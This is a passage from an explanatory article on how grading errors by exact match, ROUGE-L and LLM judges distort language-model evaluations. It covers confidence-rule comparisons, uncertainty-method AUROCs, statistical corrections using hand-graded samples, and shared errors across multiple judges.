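and shows that the measured gap between two groups differs from the true gap by exactly b_A − b_B. Crayton's groups are replies to different prompts, but the algebra is the same for different models. The study asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, and an automatic scorer flagged replies that made unsupported claims. The scorer looked good overall, with an F1 of 0.916 calculated over its verdicts. But the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the prompts, although the samples were too small to rule out chance.

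A larger check used the same 300 cases under each prompt. Based on the scorer's grades, a prompt expressing certainty in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. Based on the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Those labels came from another language model, so the study shows that the choice of grader can determine whether an effect appears, but it doesn't establish the true effect.

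### How exact match can favour the wrong confidence rule

Some systems withhold an answer unless its estimated probability of being correct is high enough. A confidence rule produces that estimate. The simplest rule prompts the model for the probability and uses the reply unchanged. Other rules adjust the reply with a curve fitted to graded answers. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a curve of any shape that never falls. A rule can also ignore the reply and give every answer the same probability.

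Researchers often compare such rules by the Brier score, the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. An answer given with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

The correctness label y comes from a grader, so when the grader rejects right answers, low confidence looks more accurate than it is. If a model gives every answer the same confidence c, and a fraction p of the answers are labelled correct, its Brier score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is lowest when c equals p. Exact match accepted 48% of the pilot answers, although 82% were right, so the best constant confidence under its labels would be 0.48. Under human labels, the Brier score for a constant of 0.48 is 0.116 worse than for a constant of 0.82.

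Feng and colleagues derive the effect for any two rules. Let a and b be the confidences that the rules give an answer, y its human label and g the grader's label. For one answer, the difference between the rules under the grader's label is

(a − g)² − (b − g)² = a² − b² − 2(a − b)g

The difference under the human label is the same with y in place of g. Subtracting one from the other cancels the squares, and averaging over all the answers gives

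D_grader − D_human = −2 × average of (a − b)(g − y)

where D is the Brier score of rule a minus that of rule b. A grading error has no effect if the two rules give the answer the same confidence. Otherwise, a false rejection favours the less confident rule and a false acceptance favours the more confident one. In one case from the pilot, the isotonic rule gave a correct answer 0.72, the model itself had said 1.00, and exact match rejected the answer. The product is −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56, which counts in favour of the isotonic rule.

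In the pilot, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed version of Qwen 3 8B answered questions from NQ-open, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The researchers used exact-match labels to fit the rules and pick the best one for each model and dataset, then had people grade answers to held-out questions. They later repeated the procedure with 255 new questions, choosing a single rule for all models and datasets. The table gives the Brier score of the chosen rules minus that of the model's own stated confidence, so a negative number means the chosen rules did better. Brackets show 95% intervals.

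| Test | Exact-match labels | Human labels | Human labels, refusals counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 141 answers | −0.239 | +0.103 (0.033 to 0.166) | +0.134 (0.071 to 0.192) |
| New questions, 144 answers | −0.121 | +0.017 (−0.031 to 0.060) | +0.051 (0.010 to 0.089) |

(The last column also includes 37 refusals in the pilot and 32 in the repeat.)

In the pilot, exact match moved the comparison by 0.342, entirely because it rejected 48 correct answers. Applying the identity to those answers gives an average difference in confidence of 0.342 × 141 / (2 × 48) = 0.50, so the chosen rules were on average 50 percentage points less confident in them than the model was.

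The harm this does depends on how much confidence a system requires before it answers. With a threshold of 0.8, the chosen rules let through 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 and blocked only 7.8 more wrong ones. The loss outweighs the benefit even if a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. With a threshold of 0.9 and a ninefold penalty for wrong answers, the chosen rules do better, but the interval is too wide to tell which choice is better.

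The result on the new questions is much weaker. The four candidate rules had similar Brier scores under human labels, between 0.116 and 0.135, so a wrong choice could worsen the score by only about 0.02. In a further check on 998 EVOUNA answers, grades from most graders, including FactForm, led to a rule within 0.002 of the best one. Only exact match and token F1 led to a clearly worse rule, by 0.042. The model judges had also led to the correct choice on the pooled pilot answers. The evidence that grading errors lead to bad confidence rules therefore applies mainly to strict string-based graders.

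A few grading errors may not matter when the methods being compared have very different scores. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared three sources of confidence by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On 500 audited answers, the calibration error was 0.036 for a probe of the model's internal states, 0.191 for stated confidence and 0.260 for token probabilities. Reviewers thought two verdicts needed correcting, and correcting them left all three figures unchanged.

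### Comparisons of uncertainty methods

Research on uncertainty methods, which are meant to detect answers that are probably wrong, has the same weakness. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. A method whose scores are unrelated to correctness has an AUROC of 0.5.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that the damage depends on whether the grader's errors are related to the uncertainty scores. Unrelated errors pull every method toward 0.5 without favouring any of them. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) give a formula for this case in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. If a grader flips each label at random with probability r, an AUROC of A becomes

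(1 − 2r)A + r

which is exact when half the answers are correct. With r at 0.1, methods that deserve 0.90 and 0.80 score 0.82 and 0.74, in the same order.

Grading errors can make a useless uncertainty method look excellent when the errors and the method both depend on the same feature, such as answer length. Suppose a model gives 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, half of each group are long, and a method treats long answers as uncertain. Its true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader rejects all 40 long correct answers and makes no other mistakes, every accepted answer is short and 50 of the 60 rejected ones are long, so the measured AUROC is 0.92.

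Several real methods depend on length in this way. One multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer, so a longer answer nearly always looks less certain. ROUGE-L, a common grader in this field, gives long answers lower scores. Santilli and colleagues tested seven graders with eight uncertainty methods and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the grader. Answer length alone did about as well as proper methods under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last under model judges. The judges also agreed most closely with human labels on 450 answers. They could still distort results if the same model both graded the answers and estimated their uncertainty.

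*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports especially large changes in the AUROCs of four methods on Mistral 7B's answers to NQ-open when the labels come from GPT-4o mini as a judge instead of ROUGE-L.

| Method | ROUGE-L labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank (how varied the model's internal states are) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (how much repeated answers differ in meaning) | 0.836 | 0.729 |
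| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Semantic entropy rose from fourth to first among the six methods tested. Perplexity's AUROC fell by 31%, which the paper reports as 45.9% because it divides the loss by the lower, final figure instead of the original. The changes were smaller for Llama 3.1 8B. They also shrank for most methods when the models were given five sample answers in the expected format, presumably because their answers then looked more like the references.

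A researcher can improve a method's apparent rank by choosing the grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues looked for the grader that gave each of 14 methods its best results. One method, which uses only the least probable word in an answer, was among the top three in 12.5% of tests when they averaged over several judges, and in 50% with the grader that suited it best. They recommend calculating the AUROC separately with several judges and averaging the results. They found that using four judges roughly halved the spread of the estimate.

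### Correcting a score with a hand-graded sample

If s and f are known, rearranging the score formula recovers the true accuracy:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. To apply it to a language model, researchers hand-grade a random sample of the model's answers, run the grader on the same sample, and estimate s and f.

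Suppose a model answers 1,200 questions and people grade a random 200 of the answers. They find 140 correct and 60 wrong. The judge accepts 133 of the correct ones and 12 of the wrong ones, so s is 0.95 and f is 0.20. It accepts 740 of the other 1,000 answers, so q is 0.74. The corrected accuracy is (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 72%.

All three inputs are estimates. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the result as

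[q(1 − q)/n + p²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers in the hand-graded sample. (Their published interval also has a small-sample adjustment.) In the example, this is 0.00103. Its square root is 0.032, so the 95% interval is about 72% ± 6.3 points.

Human graders marked 70% of the sample correct, and that figure alone has a margin of error of 6.4 points. The judge's 1,000 extra verdicts barely reduce that margin. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, its accuracy must be above about 85% before the correction can beat hand-grading alone, however many answers the judge grades.

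Prediction-powered inference uses the same data but corrects the judge's score by subtracting the average amount by which the judge overrated the hand-graded sample. The judge accepted 145 of the 200 answers in that sample and people accepted 140, so the correction is 2.5 percentage points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this estimate has a smaller variance in large samples than the one from the correction formula.

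| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, uncorrected | 74.0% | ±2.7 |
| Hand-graded sample only | 70.0% | ±6.4 |
| Correction formula | 72.0% | ±6.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 71.5% | ±5.1 |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest margin because that margin ignores the judge's errors. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the correction formula still works when the hand-graded sample has a different share of correct answers from the rest, as long as s and f are the same in both. The prediction-powered estimate becomes biased in that case. But if the hand-graded answers are a random sample of the model's own, prediction-powered inference is the better choice.

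Researchers must choose the sample at random or weight it to correct for how they chose it. Under the neutral prompt, Crayton's scorer was correct on 67% of the replies it flagged in a sample full of difficult cases, and on 96% in a representative sample.

Each model also needs its own sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where Gemma was truly 4.8 points better. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma appeared 12.7 points worse. The judge's s − f was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind, which is the raw gap divided by 0.38. Using separate rates gave an estimate close to zero, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points. A refined version of prediction-powered inference gave an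 estimate with the right sign, +14.9, but its interval excluded the true value.

That judge was exceptionally bad at grading Gemma's answers. In Feng and colleagues' test on EVOUNA, the judge that marked answers correct or incorrect had an s − f of about 0.78, which makes a correction far more stable. Fiedler recommends publishing s, f and their difference for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when the difference is small or varies between models.

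Correcting the total score doesn't correct a comparison of confidence rules, because the formula can't be used to identify which answers the grader got wrong. Feng and colleagues' identity suggests that researchers can correct the comparison by averaging (a − b)(g − y) over the hand-graded sample, doubling the result, and adding it to the Brier difference calculated from the grader's labels on the full set.

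### Why averaging runs leaves shared errors

Running a judge several times and averaging its scores is cheaper than hiring people, but it removes only part of the error. Feng and colleagues split a judge's error on an answer into a systematic part, which is the average error over many runs, and a fluctuation around that average. Averaging R independent runs divides the standard deviation of the fluctuation by √R but leaves the systematic part unchanged. If a judge rejects a correct answer in nine runs out of ten, adding runs brings the answer's average score closer to 0.1, when it should be 1.

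Current judges' scores already vary little between runs. The three reference-based judges in the EVOUNA test changed their scores by an average of 0.016 to 0.021 between runs, about a tenth of the credit they wrongly withheld from correct answers. Much of that shortfall comes from incomplete references, which are the same in every run. On 26 development answers that people judged correct but EVOUNA's labels marked wrong, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that received retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

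Using several different models as judges helps more than repeating one, but different models also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the most confident mistakes of Jev, a classifier that grades answers against rubrics. Language-model judges repeated the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. None of these studies graded short factual answers, so the figures may not carry over.

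Statistics that measure a judge's consistency without human labels can't expose such errors either. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of points, with the correct verdicts known in advance. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for the judge and 0.523 for the error-free verdicts, so it didn't reveal the judge's mistakes. The judge had accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present.
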